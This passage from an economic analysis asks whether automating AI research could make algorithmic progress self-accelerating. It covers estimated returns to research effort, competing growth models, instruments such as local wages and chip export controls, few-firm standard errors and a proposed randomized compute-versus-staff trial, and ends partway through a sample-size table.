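The middle column hardly changes, because compute and staff grew at broadly similar rates. Even if OpenAI misjudged its inputs badly, the return to all research effort lies between 0.85 and 1.29 on these growth rates. The last column changes much more and exceeds 1 only if compute's weight is below 0.16, so a forecast with fixed compute relies heavily on the assumption that labs minimise costs. The online critic who doubted this assumption offered guesses that imply a compute weight of about 0.29, which would make the return to labour 0.8.

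The right column depends on whether better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need, as Davidson argues. If the full efficiency gain carries over to experiments, useful compute grows along with A even when the number of chips is fixed, and the estimate to use is 0.96 instead of 0.32.

The difference between returns of 0.96 and 0.32 is larger than it looks. Tadepalli explains the threshold of 1 by noting that above it, each doubling of research effort leads to more than another doubling. With a return of 0.96, doubling research effort raises A by 0.96 of a doubling. That multiplies the AI researchers, which raises A by another 0.92 of a doubling, and so on. The gains shrink so slowly that the initial doubling eventually raises A by about 24 doublings above the path it would otherwise have followed. With a return of 0.32, the total is less than half a doubling.

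An estimate of 0.96 isn't precise enough to fall reliably on either side of 1. Several corrections would move it:

- The growth rate for compute describes spending. If the price of an operation fell by 30% a year, the quantity of compute grew faster than spending did, and the return is 0.79.
- If A grew tenfold a year, as Ho guessed in 2026, the return is 2.0. The return to labour alone is then 0.67, still below 1.
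- The calculation assumes a constant pace, although Ho and Whitfill suspect that reasoning models sped progress up. If the pace was rising by 10% a year and φ is 0.5, the return is 1.13.

### Where the growth ratio comes from

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) popularized this kind of estimate. Bloom, Jones and colleagues wrote long-run growth as the number of effective researchers times research productivity, and found that productivity had fallen sharply while the number of researchers grew many times over. Doubling computer chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

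That finding is compatible with a high return to research. An 18-fold increase in researchers over about four decades is roughly 7% a year. If chip density doubled every two years, it grew by about 35% a year in logarithms, so the growth ratio is about 5. Although ideas became much harder to find, each 1% increase in researchers still came with about a 5% increase in density. Falling research productivity implies that φ is below 1, but it doesn't imply that the return to research is below 1.

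For the whole American economy, Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply a return of 0.32 if λ is 1. Erdil and colleagues checked this and several other cases by fitting versions of the idea production function with random shocks. The bracketed ranges in the table contain 90% of the probability.

| Field | Measure of research input | Growth ratio | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity | Researchers | 0.27 | 0.25 |
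| Stockfish, a chess program | Tests of proposed changes | 2.4 | 0.83 |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.45 | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.66 | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) |
| Solvers for logic problems | Authors of papers | 4.17 | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) |
| Linear programming | Authors of papers | 1.51 | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) |

The two methods agree closely for US productivity, but this offers limited reassurance. Erdil and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that λ is zero, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. The growth ratio would be 0.27 even if that were true, because a ratio can be calculated for any two growing series, whether or not one affects the other.

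Stockfish has the best data, with 255 measurements of efficiency between 2013 and 2024. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and tests by 23%, which makes the growth ratio almost three times the fitted return. The fitted exponents, λ = 0.39 and 1−φ = 0.48, imply that this growth in testing could sustain progress of only about 19% a year. They also imply that the gap between the actual and sustainable pace takes nearly eight years to halve, so the data cover a long adjustment and the growth ratio overstates the return.

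The Stockfish estimate also has weaknesses. Counting tests leaves out the programmers who write the changes, and volunteers may run more tests when the project looks promising, which is the transmission bias discussed earlier. Erdil and colleagues also found that the exponents depend substantially on assumptions about the random shocks. Still, the hypothesis that λ is zero is rejected for Stockfish, with a p-value of 0.004.

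For each of the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress. They combined it with a wide prior distribution that gave the return a 90% chance of lying between 0.03 and 37.5. One observation narrowed this range greatly, partly because they chose a prior in which steady exponential growth was the typical outcome. The estimates therefore stay fairly close to the growth ratios. The highest estimate, for logic solvers, also relies on a rough rate of progress. That rate combines a claim that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

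Ho and Whitfill used a similar method with counts of papers, and their central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Counting papers gives higher estimates than using OpenAI's inputs because a whole field grows more slowly than a single fast-growing lab. If A triples every year while the number of papers doubles, the ratio is 1.6. Ho and Whitfill note that the Cobb-Douglas correction for fixed compute divides all these estimates by three, which brings them all below 1.

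### Two growth models that fit the same trends

The idea production function belongs to a family that economists call semi-endogenous growth models. In these models φ is below 1, so growth lasts only while research effort keeps growing. Schumpeterian growth models, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, explain the same history differently. Ideas don't get harder to find, but a growing economy makes more and more products, and research has to spread across them. One equation covers both:

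g_A = θ · A^(φ−1) · (F/Q)^λ

Here Q is the number of products. In the semi-endogenous model, Q is constant and φ is below 1. In the Schumpeterian model, φ is 1 and Q grows as fast as F in the long run. If research effort triples every year and A grows at a constant rate, both models fit perfectly. An economist who considers only one explanation for the drag, whether ideas getting harder to find or growth in Q, will therefore attribute all of it to that explanation.

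An AI lab may have its own version of Q, such as the number of separate products and kinds of model it develops. Suppose a lab tripled its research staff while adding coding agents, video models and robotics to its chatbot. Steady progress in each area would not be evidence that ideas had become harder to find. If φ were 1, automated researchers concentrated on a fixed set of problems could set off explosive growth for any λ above zero, but they would produce only steady progress if they spread over new problems as fast as their numbers grew.

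Economists have used cointegration tests to try to decide between the models. Two trending series are cointegrated if some fixed combination of them keeps returning to a stable level. When the pace of progress is steady, the semi-endogenous model predicts that ln A and ln F are cointegrated, and the coefficient that links them is the return to research. The Schumpeterian model predicts that ln F and ln Q are cointegrated, so research per product should be stable.

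Ha and Howitt (2007), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, found that American data did not fit the semi-endogenous prediction, because the growth rate of research input had fallen threefold since the early 1950s while productivity growth showed no lasting decline. The Schumpeterian model also did better in their forecasting exercises. A defender of the semi-endogenous model can reply that productivity growth adjusts slowly when research grows by only a few percent a year, so part of the slowdown might not yet have appeared.

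Later work has not settled the question. Some economists find strong support for semi-endogenous growth when they change the sample and the tests, but the results of these tests can depend on how many past years they include. *Accounting for Productivity Growth* reports that the better-fitting model varies even within South African manufacturing. Chemicals, machinery and transport equipment, and basic iron and steel fit the Schumpeterian model, while other sectors fit the semi-endogenous one. AI labs have about ten years of data, and Douglas and Verstyuk warn that even several decades of annual observations are a small sample when each year closely resembles the last.

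A variable can also be missing because it has never mattered before. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that today's tools limit how much research a field can usefully do at once. Some steps in an experiment must wait for earlier ones, and a million researchers need some way to avoid duplicating one another's work. In his model, progress is limited by whichever is scarcer, raw research inputs or the technology for dividing and combining work.

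Trammell thinks inputs have usually constrained progress more than the limit on parallel work has, so past data contain little information about that limit. In his model, a growth ratio below 1 still rules out an explosion with fixed inputs, but a ratio above 1 no longer guarantees one, because the outcome then also depends on how quickly better technology raises the limit on parallel work.

### Research done outside the lab

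OpenAI's algorithms also improve because of research that OpenAI didn't pay for. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which pass information past some of a network's layers. The Transformer uses them, but much of the idea came from work in computer vision. Measuring inputs at only a few labs leaves out such research.

Ho and Whitfill expect this to make the estimated return too low. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than the labs', so adding them would reduce g_F. They also mention that academics often can't check whether their methods work at the scale of frontier models, which is a reason to give outside work little weight.

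The original estimate of 0.96 can be too low for a forecast about the whole field's research and too high for one about OpenAI's alone. Suppose half of the relevant effort comes from outside OpenAI and grows by 0.3 a year in logarithms, while OpenAI's grows by 1.15. Total effort then grows by 0.725, and the return to all research is 1.1/0.725, or 1.5. If only OpenAI increases its effort, by 1%, total effort rises by 0.5%, so the return to its own research is 0.76.

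Whether an explosion occurs inside one company depends on the lower return, unless outside research also speeds up. If every lab automated its research at the same time, the relevant return would be closer to the higher one. Erdil and colleagues describe the same difficulty as a choice between narrow and broad measures of input. Narrow measures often grow much faster in young fields because they start from a smaller base.

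### When capability pays for research

Better models attract customers and investors, whose money pays for more chips and researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but outside investment still funds most of their spending. Research budgets therefore depend on what investors expect from future models as well as on current sales.

This feedback can make the growth ratio misleading. Suppose A triples every year entirely because of outside research, and investors expand a lab's research budget in proportion to A. The ratio is then 1, even if the lab's own research contributes nothing. Comparing this year's progress with last year's budget doesn't help when growth is steady, because last year's budget is always a third of this year's. Growth would have to be uneven for us to tell whether budgets rise before progress or after it.

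In a forecast, the same feedback adds to the effect of research through the economic loop described earlier. Including it in Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration requires five more elasticities, such as how strongly a company's budget responds to its models' capability. Nobody has measured these elasticities well.

Davidson and colleagues simulated a similar system, calibrated to trends in AI progress. In their simulation, full automation of software research, with only 5% automation in other sectors, led to infinite growth within six years. This timing is only as reliable as the elasticities used in the simulation.

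### The 2026 calibration

Cunningham and colleagues also made a rough estimate of whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration. They left out the loops through revenue and multiplied three quantities:

(return to research) × (rise in research effort per point of capability) × (points of capability per unit of ln A) > 1

They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. To estimate the return, they assumed that A, staff and compute for experiments all tripled each year, so the ratio is ln 3/ln 3, or 1. The last quantity is about 6.5, which means that doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to the index. They assumed that doubling A adds the same amount.

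Progress therefore sustains its own acceleration if one more point of capability raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to reach this threshold it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

For the observed figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of 9% per point, since the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over those 16 points.

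The fourfold figure is probably too high. It comes from a survey of engineers' own judgements, published with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. It also describes people's work, not total research effort. In a Cobb-Douglas function with a weight of one third on labour, quadrupling effective labour raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

A separate method from Cunningham and colleagues also suggests a low figure. They measure AI labour as the compute used to run AI researchers, adjusted for the models' quality. Each point of capability then raises research effort by γ times that compute's share of R&D spending, where γ here measures how well quality substitutes for quantity. Studies from 2023 imply that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, research effort would rise by 15% per point only if labs spent more than half their R&D budgets on running AI researchers.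 At Anthropic, AI-driven research used about 12% of AI R&D compute in one week of July 2026. But the estimates of γ are old and combine results from different tasks, so they may not describe current research agents.

The threshold is uncertain too. If A grew tenfold a year, with the same growth in inputs, the return would be 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, below the observed 9%. Counting the compute that runs AI researchers would instead raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If such compute averaged 5% of R&D spending while growing at that rate, research effort would be growing about 4.5-fold a year instead of threefold. With A still tripling, the return would fall to 0.73 and the threshold would rise to about 21%.

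The 9% is also an average over more than a year, while acceleration depends on the gain from the next point. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. Suppose the first 12 of the 16 points doubled research effort and the last 4 doubled it again. The average would still be 9% per point, but the last 4 points would each have added about 19%, which is above the threshold.

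## Instruments, natural experiments and inference with few firms

At AI labs, compute, staff, pay and algorithms have grown together, and each has helped fund or speed up the others. To estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, an economist needs price changes caused by something outside this loop. Grossman and Oberfield, in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, compare the problem to estimating a demand curve when both supply and demand are shifting. Prices and quantities alone don't show the slope of the demand curve, so the economist has to find something that shifts only supply.

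### What an instrument has to do

Suppose a regional electricity subsidy cuts the price of compute by 10% for some labs, and those labs then use 5% more compute per researcher than the others. The estimate of σ is the second change divided by the first, or about 0.5. The subsidy is an instrument if it meets two conditions. It has to move the relative price w/p noticeably (relevance), and it must affect compute per researcher only through that price (exclusion). If it also changes the bias in technology, B_K/B_L, the estimate becomes

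σ + (σ−1) · (change in ln(B_K/B_L) ÷ change in ln(w/p))

This is the omitted-trend formula applied only to the changes that come with the instrument. Because the formula divides by the instrument's effect on the price, a weak instrument can cause a large error. If the true σ is 0.5, a 2% shift in B_K/B_L moves the estimate by 0.1 when the instrument changes the price by 10%, but by 1 when it changes the price by 1%.

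An instrument for σ can affect a lab's overall productivity as long as it doesn't change B_K/B_L, but an instrument for the idea production function must be unrelated to any kind of productivity.

### The standard set by manufacturing

*The Micro Elasticity of Substitution and Non-Neutral Technology* (Raval, 2018) uses wage differences between 722 local labour markets in the United States. Plants in the same industry and year pay similar prices for machines wherever they are, but they pay local wages. Comparing them within a single year keeps national trends in technology out of the estimate. The wage differences are also persistent, with a correlation of 0.93 between 1990 and 2000, so plants have had time to adjust to them.

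In 1987, the ratio of capital costs to labour costs was about 20% lower in areas where wages were about 50% higher. The elasticity of that ratio to the wage is therefore ln(0.8)/ln(1.5), or about −0.55. This equals σ−1, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, so σ is about 0.45. Raval's ordinary regressions gave 0.3 to 0.5 across five censuses, after adjusting wages for workers' education, experience and other characteristics. With unadjusted wages, the estimates were closer to 1, at 0.48 to 0.58, as expected if high-wage areas have more skilled workers.

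High wages could also reflect technology that makes local workers more productive, so Raval used three sets of instruments. The first relies on climate and terrain, because people accept lower wages in pleasant places. The second is a shift-share instrument, which multiplies each industry's share of local employment by that industry's national growth. If hospitals expand nationally, towns with many hospitals see more competition for workers, for reasons unrelated to their factories. Raval excluded manufacturing so that factories' own technology could not affect the instrument. The third set uses predicted changes in the local mix of high-wage and low-wage industries, and national changes in what each industry pays.

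The F-statistic in the table measures how well an instrument predicts the wage, and economists usually worry when it is below about 10. All the results use the unadjusted wages.

| Instrument | σ across five censuses | F-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Climate and terrain | 0.40 to 0.55 | 8 to 14 |
| National growth of local industries | 0.31 to 0.52 | 7 to 257 |
| Local mix of high-wage and low-wage industries | 0.36 to 0.56 | 8 to 73 |
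| All together | 0.41 to 0.54 | 34 to 99 |

Raval's tests rejected the exclusion condition for climate and terrain in every census, and for each of the other two sets of instruments in two of the five. Further checks suggested that the violations were small, and with more than 180,000 plants, a test can detect a violation too small to matter. The agreement between the instruments is more persuasive, because a flaw in using climate as an instrument is unlikely to apply to hospital growth as well.

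Oberfield and Raval then worked out the elasticity for manufacturing as a whole, which adds shifts in production between plants to the substitution within them. In the simplest version of the model,

σ for the industry = (1−χ) · σ within plants + χ · ε

Here ε measures how readily customers switch between plants, and χ, between 0 and 1, measures how much plants differ in their use of capital. In 1987 χ averaged about 0.1 and the plant elasticity averaged 0.43. A fuller model includes materials and replaces ε with a value that averaged 2.9. The industry elasticity is then 0.9 × 0.43 + 0.1 × 2.9, or 0.68. Shifts between industries raise the elasticity for all manufacturing to 0.72.

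The often-quoted elasticity of about 0.7 comes from Oberfield and Raval's 2014 draft, in which they found it roughly stable over time. In the version published in 2021, they give a range of 0.5 to 0.7 and report that the elasticity fell from 0.72 in 1987 to 0.54 in 2007. Their draft estimates for other countries were 0.81 for Chile, 0.84 for Colombia and 1.15 for India.

These values are weak evidence about AI research. They were estimated for machines and buildings in factories, from wage differences of perhaps 50%, whereas forecasters ask about a hundredfold increase in research labour. The figure for all manufacturing also includes customers' choices between plants, so the plant elasticity of 0.3 to 0.5 is the closer counterpart to a team's choice between another researcher and more experiments.

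The method for aggregating plant elasticities into an industry elasticity could still be useful inside a lab. Suppose σ is 0.5 within each research team, χ is 0.1, and managers move money between teams with an elasticity of 3 when relative costs change. The lab's elasticity is then 0.75. A study of single teams would therefore understate how well the whole lab can substitute compute for staff.

### The local-wage instrument for AI labs

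Whitfill and Wu used a similar idea in an appendix to their study of four labs. Their instrument for w/p is the local wage of skilled workers, converted at the current exchange rate. They argue that local wage trends are unlikely to affect a global AI company's technology in the short run, except by making labour more expensive.

| | Compute specification | Frontier-experiments specification |
|---|---|---|
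| σ, ordinary regression | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| σ with local wages as instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Standard error | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| F-statistic | 125 | 9.9 |

The F-statistic of 125 may reflect only a shared trend, because any two series that rise steadily will predict each other. Raval compared places within a single year, while Whitfill and Wu follow a few places over time without year effects or a time trend. If local wages rise by a constant percentage each year, the instrument carries the same information as the calendar year. The estimate is then the growth of ln(K/L) divided by the growth of ln(w/p), which is also what ordinary regression gives when the trends are steady. The similarity of the two estimates, 2.58 and 2.77, is therefore not evidence that the instrument removed any bias.

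Whitfill and Wu report the F-statistic for their instrument, local wages, but not its coefficient, which would help show whether the instrument is driving the relative price w/p. Their published results imply that ln(w/p) rose by roughly 0.55 a year, mostly because compute became cheaper. If skilled local wages rose by 4% a year, each 1% rise in local wages would be associated with a rise of about 14% in w/p. Local wages can't affect a lab's payroll that much, let alone the price of chips.

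Adding training compute, another rising series, cuts the F-statistic from 125 to 9.9, which suggests that most of the instrument's apparent strength came from the common trend. The instrument also does not address the assumed one-third ratio of research to training compute, so the frontier-experiments coefficient still describes only headcount.

The exclusion restriction is also doubtful. OpenAI and Anthropic are both in San Francisco, where AI companies compete with other employers for the same engineers. If better coding tools make engineers more valuable, they raise both local wages and B_L. Raval's remedy would be to predict wages from industries unrelated to technology, but the four labs are in only three cities, so the instrument would consist of three series.

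The exchange rate may be the most useful part of the instrument. After Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016, the pound fell from an average of about $1.53 in 2015 to $1.29 in 2017. DeepMind pays its London staff in pounds, but chip prices are mostly in dollars. Its researchers therefore became about 16% cheaper relative to compute, for reasons unrelated to AI. An economist could test whether DeepMind's compute per researcher then grew more slowly than before. But this is one event at one lab, and DeepMind may have raised salaries to keep researchers who could move abroad.

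### Export controls on Chinese labs

US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China are the most obvious natural experiment, because they affect some labs and not others. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), the October 2022 controls were the first to directly target the computing behind frontier AI.

The US export controls had little effect at first. Export Compliance Daily's *New US Export Controls Not Having Major Impact on China AI Sector* (2023) cites a Reuters report that Nvidia was selling slowed-down versions of its chips in China, and that even these were an improvement for Chinese firms. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on one such chip, the H800. Later rounds of controls in October 2023 and December 2024 closed loopholes, so an economist would have to measure how much each round raised the cost of compute instead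 of comparing the periods before and after the controls.

That cost is hard to observe. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes Chinese labs renting compute through the cloud and smuggling chips. When compute is rationed, its listed price understates its scarcity. A shortage may also show up outside research. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* reports that Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) capped new sign-ups for its coding product at 20% of their earlier daily level because its servers were overwhelmed. If labs protect their experiments by turning customers away, the controls barely change research compute.

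Exclusion is the more serious problem, because scarce compute gives a lab a reason to develop methods that save it. Suppose the controls double the price of compute and the lab responds by making each chip twice as useful. The price of useful compute hasn't changed, so the lab wants as much useful compute per researcher as before, which takes half as many chips. Compute per researcher halves when its price doubles, so the estimated elasticity is 1 whatever the true σ. If B_K, the usefulness of each chip, rises by only 50%, a true σ of 0.5 gives an estimate of 0.79.

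An earlier American export rule shows that such responses can be large. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a 2007 rule on civilian products with military uses. The first draft covered 77 product categories, and officials removed 18 of them after a review. The study, which is among the most careful on export controls, compares Chinese firms that had imported the controlled products with firms that had imported only the removed ones. Imports of the controlled products from the United States fell by 89.5%. Research and development (R&D) spending rose by 49.1%, patent applications by 41.3% and the number of active inventors by 30.4%. This kind of response would invalidate the controls as an instrument for σ, unless the innovation left the relative usefulness of the inputs unchanged.

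The timing of the controls also depends on what Chinese labs achieve. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that was much better than many people had expected. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* describes how the US Commerce Department responded by limiting the H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier rules. The price of compute therefore rose just after a Chinese lab had become unusually efficient with its chips. If σ is below 1, this too pushes the estimate towards 1.

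The later relaxation of the controls could help separate the two effects. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, write that a decision to allow sales of the H200, a more powerful chip, helps Chinese firms make up for their lack of compute in the short term. If a lab had only been responding to the price, it should return to its old mix of compute and staff when chips become available again. It would keep any methods it learned during the shortage, so a partial return would suggest that the technology had also changed.

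Compute may also be harder to measure where the export controls bind. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that the controls gave Chinese owners reasons to hide their machines, but judges that the effect on its own data was limited. If the price of compute rose by 50% and labs hid a fifth of their chips, the hidden chips alone would add 0.55 to the estimate of σ.

Whitfill and Wu can't use the controls because the only Chinese lab in their panel, DeepSeek, enters in 2023. *Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition* (2026), a conference paper, studies the controls' effect on a different outcome, AI benchmark scores, and finds that gains followed successive rounds of restrictions on Nvidia's chips. Benchmark scores were rising almost everywhere in those years, and they reflect copying from rivals as well as a lab's own research. To estimate σ, an economist would need data on compute,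 staff and pay at several Chinese labs, starting before October 2022.

### Chip shortages and delayed data centres

A worldwide chip shortage raises prices for every lab at once, so year effects absorb the price change. Differences in how many chips each lab gets during a shortage could help, but suppliers may favour the customers with the best prospects or the most money, and those labs may also have the best technology.

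Economists could adapt the shift-share design to this problem. Some labs rely mainly on Nvidia's chips, while others use many designed by Google or Amazon. An economist could record each lab's mix of chips in one year and multiply it by later changes in the price of each type. This would give labs different predicted prices in the same year. The old mix would have to be unrelated to later changes in B_K/B_L, which is questionable if a lab chose its chips to suit the research it was planning.

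Delays to individual data centres look more promising. If a storm or a late grid connection holds up one lab's new building by six months, the cause has little to do with that lab's algorithms. Delays also hit different labs at different times, so year effects don't remove them. An economist would need the original schedule to avoid counting delays that the lab chose because of disappointing research or funding. A delay reduces the quantity of compute without changing its listed price, so it is easier to use for estimating how progress responds to compute than for estimating σ. The estimate would cover only the short-run response, and labs can replace some of the lost compute by renting chips or serving fewer customers. This is only a proposal for now, and it would require the labs' internal records.

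*The De-democratization of AI* (2020) uses the unexpected success of deep learning on graphics chips in an image-recognition contest as a natural experiment. It examines which organisations took part in AI research afterwards, because only some could exploit the newly useful hardware. The event is a poor instrument for σ because people discovered a better way to use the chips, which is a rise in B_K.

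### Visa rules

Immigration rules can change the supply of researchers without changing the price of compute. In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) compared groups of scientists before and after tensions rose between the United States and China, to see how the tensions affected students' movements and scientists' productivity. They studied academic science. A similar study of AI labs would be harder because the same tensions led to the chip controls, so a fall in Chinese recruits would coincide with a change in access to compute.

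A visa lottery is a much cleaner instrument. For years the US government drew H-1B work visas at random when applications exceeded the quota, so winning had nothing to do with a lab's technology. But the lottery barely changes the size of a large lab's staff. If a lab with 1,000 researchers enters 40 candidates with a one-in-three chance each, it wins about 13 visas, and luck typically changes that number by about 3, or 0.3% of its staff. Some candidates who lose can also work for the lab from abroad. A lottery could be informative for hundreds of small AI companies, but they might combine compute and staff differently from the frontier labs.

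### Taxes on research

From 2022, American companies had to spread the tax deduction for domestic research costs, including programmers' salaries, over five years instead of taking it immediately. A law passed in July 2025 restored the immediate deduction. Congress did not write either change with AI labs' input mix in mind. Because the rule was introduced and then reversed, its effect is easier to distinguish from a trend.

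The change in cost was small, however. At a tax rate of 21% and an interest rate of 8%, spreading the deduction reduces its value from $21 to about $17.40 per $100 of salary. The after-tax cost of that salary rises from $79 to $82.60, or by about 4.5%. Raising σ from 0.5 to 1.5 therefore changes the predicted response of compute per researcher by only about 4.5 percentage points, while estimates of a lab's research compute can be wrong by a factor of two. The rule also mainly affects labs inside profitable companies such as Google and Meta, because labs that lose billions of dollars pay little or no corporate tax.

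The after-tax price of compute changed at the same time. The salary rule also covered other research costs, possibly including rented computing. The immediate deduction for newly bought equipment, such as chips, began to shrink in 2023, and the 2025 law also restored it. An economist would therefore have to calculate each company's after-tax prices for staff, rented chips and owned chips. Using these changes to estimate σ at AI labs is still a proposal.

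Research on R&D tax credits offers a better model. In 2008 Britain raised the asset limit for its more generous credit from €43 million to €86 million. Economists could compare companies just below the new limit with companies just above it, using assets from the year before so that companies could not have adjusted them to qualify. The two groups should have had similar technology, and there were enough companies near the limit for chance differences to average out. A study of AI companies could also use earlier characteristics to measure exposure, such as each company's tax position and American payroll in 2021, but it would not have a large number of similar firms to compare.

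### Standard errors with four firms

Even with a perfect instrument, uncertainty would still be hard to judge. Whitfill and Wu cluster their standard errors by firm, which allows a firm's unexplained deviations to be correlated from year to year. The method adds up each firm's deviations, weighted by the explanatory variable, and measures how much the totals vary between firms. Its justification assumes many firms. With four, it estimates a variance from four totals, only three of which can vary freely because the regression forces them to sum to zero. The totals also tend to be too small, because the regression is fitted to the same data and absorbs some of each firm's deviations.

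A common partial correction is to multiply the standard error by 3.18 instead of the usual 1.96 for a 95% interval. Whitfill and Wu's compute specification for 2020 onwards then gives an interval for σ from −0.7 to 3.6, which covers almost every value anyone has proposed. For the frontier-experiments specification with the local-wage instrument, the estimate is 0.13 and the interval runs from −1.1 to 1.3, so compute and research staff could still be substitutes. Even these intervals may be too narrow, because DeepMind and OpenAI account for about 21 of the 27 observations. The local-wage instrument also has the same value for OpenAI and Anthropic, so it would be safer to treat them as one cluster in that regression, which leaves three clusters.

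The wild bootstrap is more careful. The economist assumes a value for σ, such as 1, and calculates each firm's deviations from the model's predictions under that value. A computer then creates artificial datasets in which each firm's deviations either all keep their signs or all have them reversed, and re-estimates σ on each dataset. If the real data give a more extreme result than nearly all the artificial datasets, the economist rejects the assumed value.

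Four firms give 2^4, or 16, combinations of signs, which come in mirror-image pairs. The smallest two-sided p-value is therefore 2/16, or 0.125, so this version of the test can never reject at the usual 5% level. It needs at least six firms, for which the smallest p-value is 0.03. Other versions avoid this limit by multiplying the deviations by a wider range of random numbers, but they still rely on four independent histories.

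A randomisation test instead compares the actual estimate with the estimates obtained by supposing that the event had struck different labs. If export controls hit two labs out of eight, there are 28 possible pairs, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/28, or about 0.04. But the test assumes that every pair was equally likely, which is false here because the US government would not have imposed these controls on OpenAI and Anthropic. For a visa lottery, the assumption is true by design. For data-centre delays, it might be roughly true of the dates, and ten unrelated delays would provide many possible patterns even with only four labs, so extra events can partly make up for a shortage of firms.

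Both methods correct for understating the uncertainty due to chance, but neither removes bias from the estimate. If technology and prices moved together in every lab, even a confidence interval of the right width would be centered on a biased estimate.

### Trends that fit too well

Steady growth can also make unrelated series look related. If two unrelated series each rise by 0.4 a year in logarithms for 11 years, with independent random deviations of about 0.2 around their trends, a regression of one on the other typically explains about 95% of the variation. Whitfill and Wu's compute specification explains 86%, so its good fit is not evidence that labs were responding to prices. Series without a fixed trend can mislead in the same way if their shocks last, because two such series often drift in the same direction for years.

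A simple check would be to use the calendar year as the instrument instead of the local wage. If the estimate stayed near 2.77, the local wages would have added nothing beyond the passage of time. Another check is to run the regression on yearly changes, which turns a steady trend into a constant that the regression can absorb. Inoue and colleagues combined yearly changes with shift-share instruments in a study of capital, labour and energy in 12 countries, and found elasticities significantly below 1.

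Using yearly changes would leave 23 observations in Whitfill and Wu's panel, and many would be unreliable because training compute figures are carried forward in years without a major release. The recorded change is zero in such a year and too large in the next, even if the lab's research compute grew smoothly.

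## Experiments and surveys inside AI research

An AI lab could measure how well compute can replace researchers by randomly assigning more compute to some teams and more people to others, rather than waiting for an outside event such as a storm that delays a data centre. AI labs do not appear to have published such a trial, but researchers have tried or proposed several less demanding ways to measure the same thing.

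### What a lottery removes

Teams with promising ideas tend to get more compute, so a simple regression overstates compute's effect. A lottery assigns extra compute at random, so it is unrelated to unobserved productivity, ω. Random assignment also prevents bias from the omitted trend in technology. All the teams work in the same months with the same tools, so if coding assistants improve halfway through the trial, B_K/B_L changes for winners and losers alike. Because the trial measures progress directly, the economist doesn't need data on wages or chip prices, or the assumption that the lab minimises its costs.

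Winning teams may lend their extra chips to colleagues, and losing teams may borrow some. The economist can then use the lottery result as an instrument, dividing the difference in progress between winning and losing teams by the difference in the compute they actually used. Getting people to keep to their assignment is hard, though. METR (2026) described selection problems in its research on how AI tools affect software developers' productivity. It thought better compliance would reduce these problems, and suggested shorter, more intensive experiments and possibly higher pay.

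### Four groups of teams

To estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, the lab has to vary both inputs. It can divide its teams at random into four groups. One keeps its usual resources, one gets twice the compute, one gets twice the staff, and one gets twice as much of both. After six months, the lab measures how much each team's methods have improved the efficiency of training the same reference model. Suppose the average gains are:

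| | Usual compute | Double compute |
|---|---|---|
| Usual staff | 10% | 14% |
| Double staff | 12% | 18% |

Doubling both inputs doubles research effort and multiplies the gain by 1.8, so λ is ln 1.8/ln 2, or 0.85. Researchers cannot estimate λ and φ separately from steady growth, but the algorithms change so little during this trial that φ has little effect on the estimate.

If σ were 1, the effects of the two inputs would multiply. Extra staff raises the gain 1.2-fold and extra compute raises it 1.4-fold, so both together would raise it 1.68-fold, to 16.8%. The actual 18% is higher, which means that the inputs are complements. To get an exact value, let r_L and r_K be the increases in research effort from doubling staff alone and compute alone. These are 1.2^(1/λ) = 1.24 and 1.4^(1/λ) = 1.49. The CES function then implies

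r_L^ρ + r_K^ρ = 1 + 2^ρ, where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The solution is ρ = −0.73, or σ = 0.58.

Adding the separate gains instead of multiplying them would be a mistake. Staff adds 2 percentage points and compute adds 4, so addition gives 16% for both together. A result of exactly 16% would put σ at about 3, so a result above 16% is not necessarily a sign of complements. Strong substitutes and clear complements are only 2 percentage points apart in the last cell of the table, so the trial has to be very precise.

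### How many teams

The interaction is the logarithm of the ratio between the last cell and its predicted value if σ = 1, here ln(18/16.8) = 0.07. With n teams in each group, its standard error is 2s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the logarithm of progress among teams with the same resources. If s is 0.5, a team one standard deviation above the mean makes about 65% more progress than a typical team. A trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% level if the effect is 2.8 times its standard error. The table uses the example's values for σ, λ and the weight on compute, and varies only the size of the treatment.

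| High budget relative to low budget | Interaction | Total teams if s = 0.5 | Total teams if s = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
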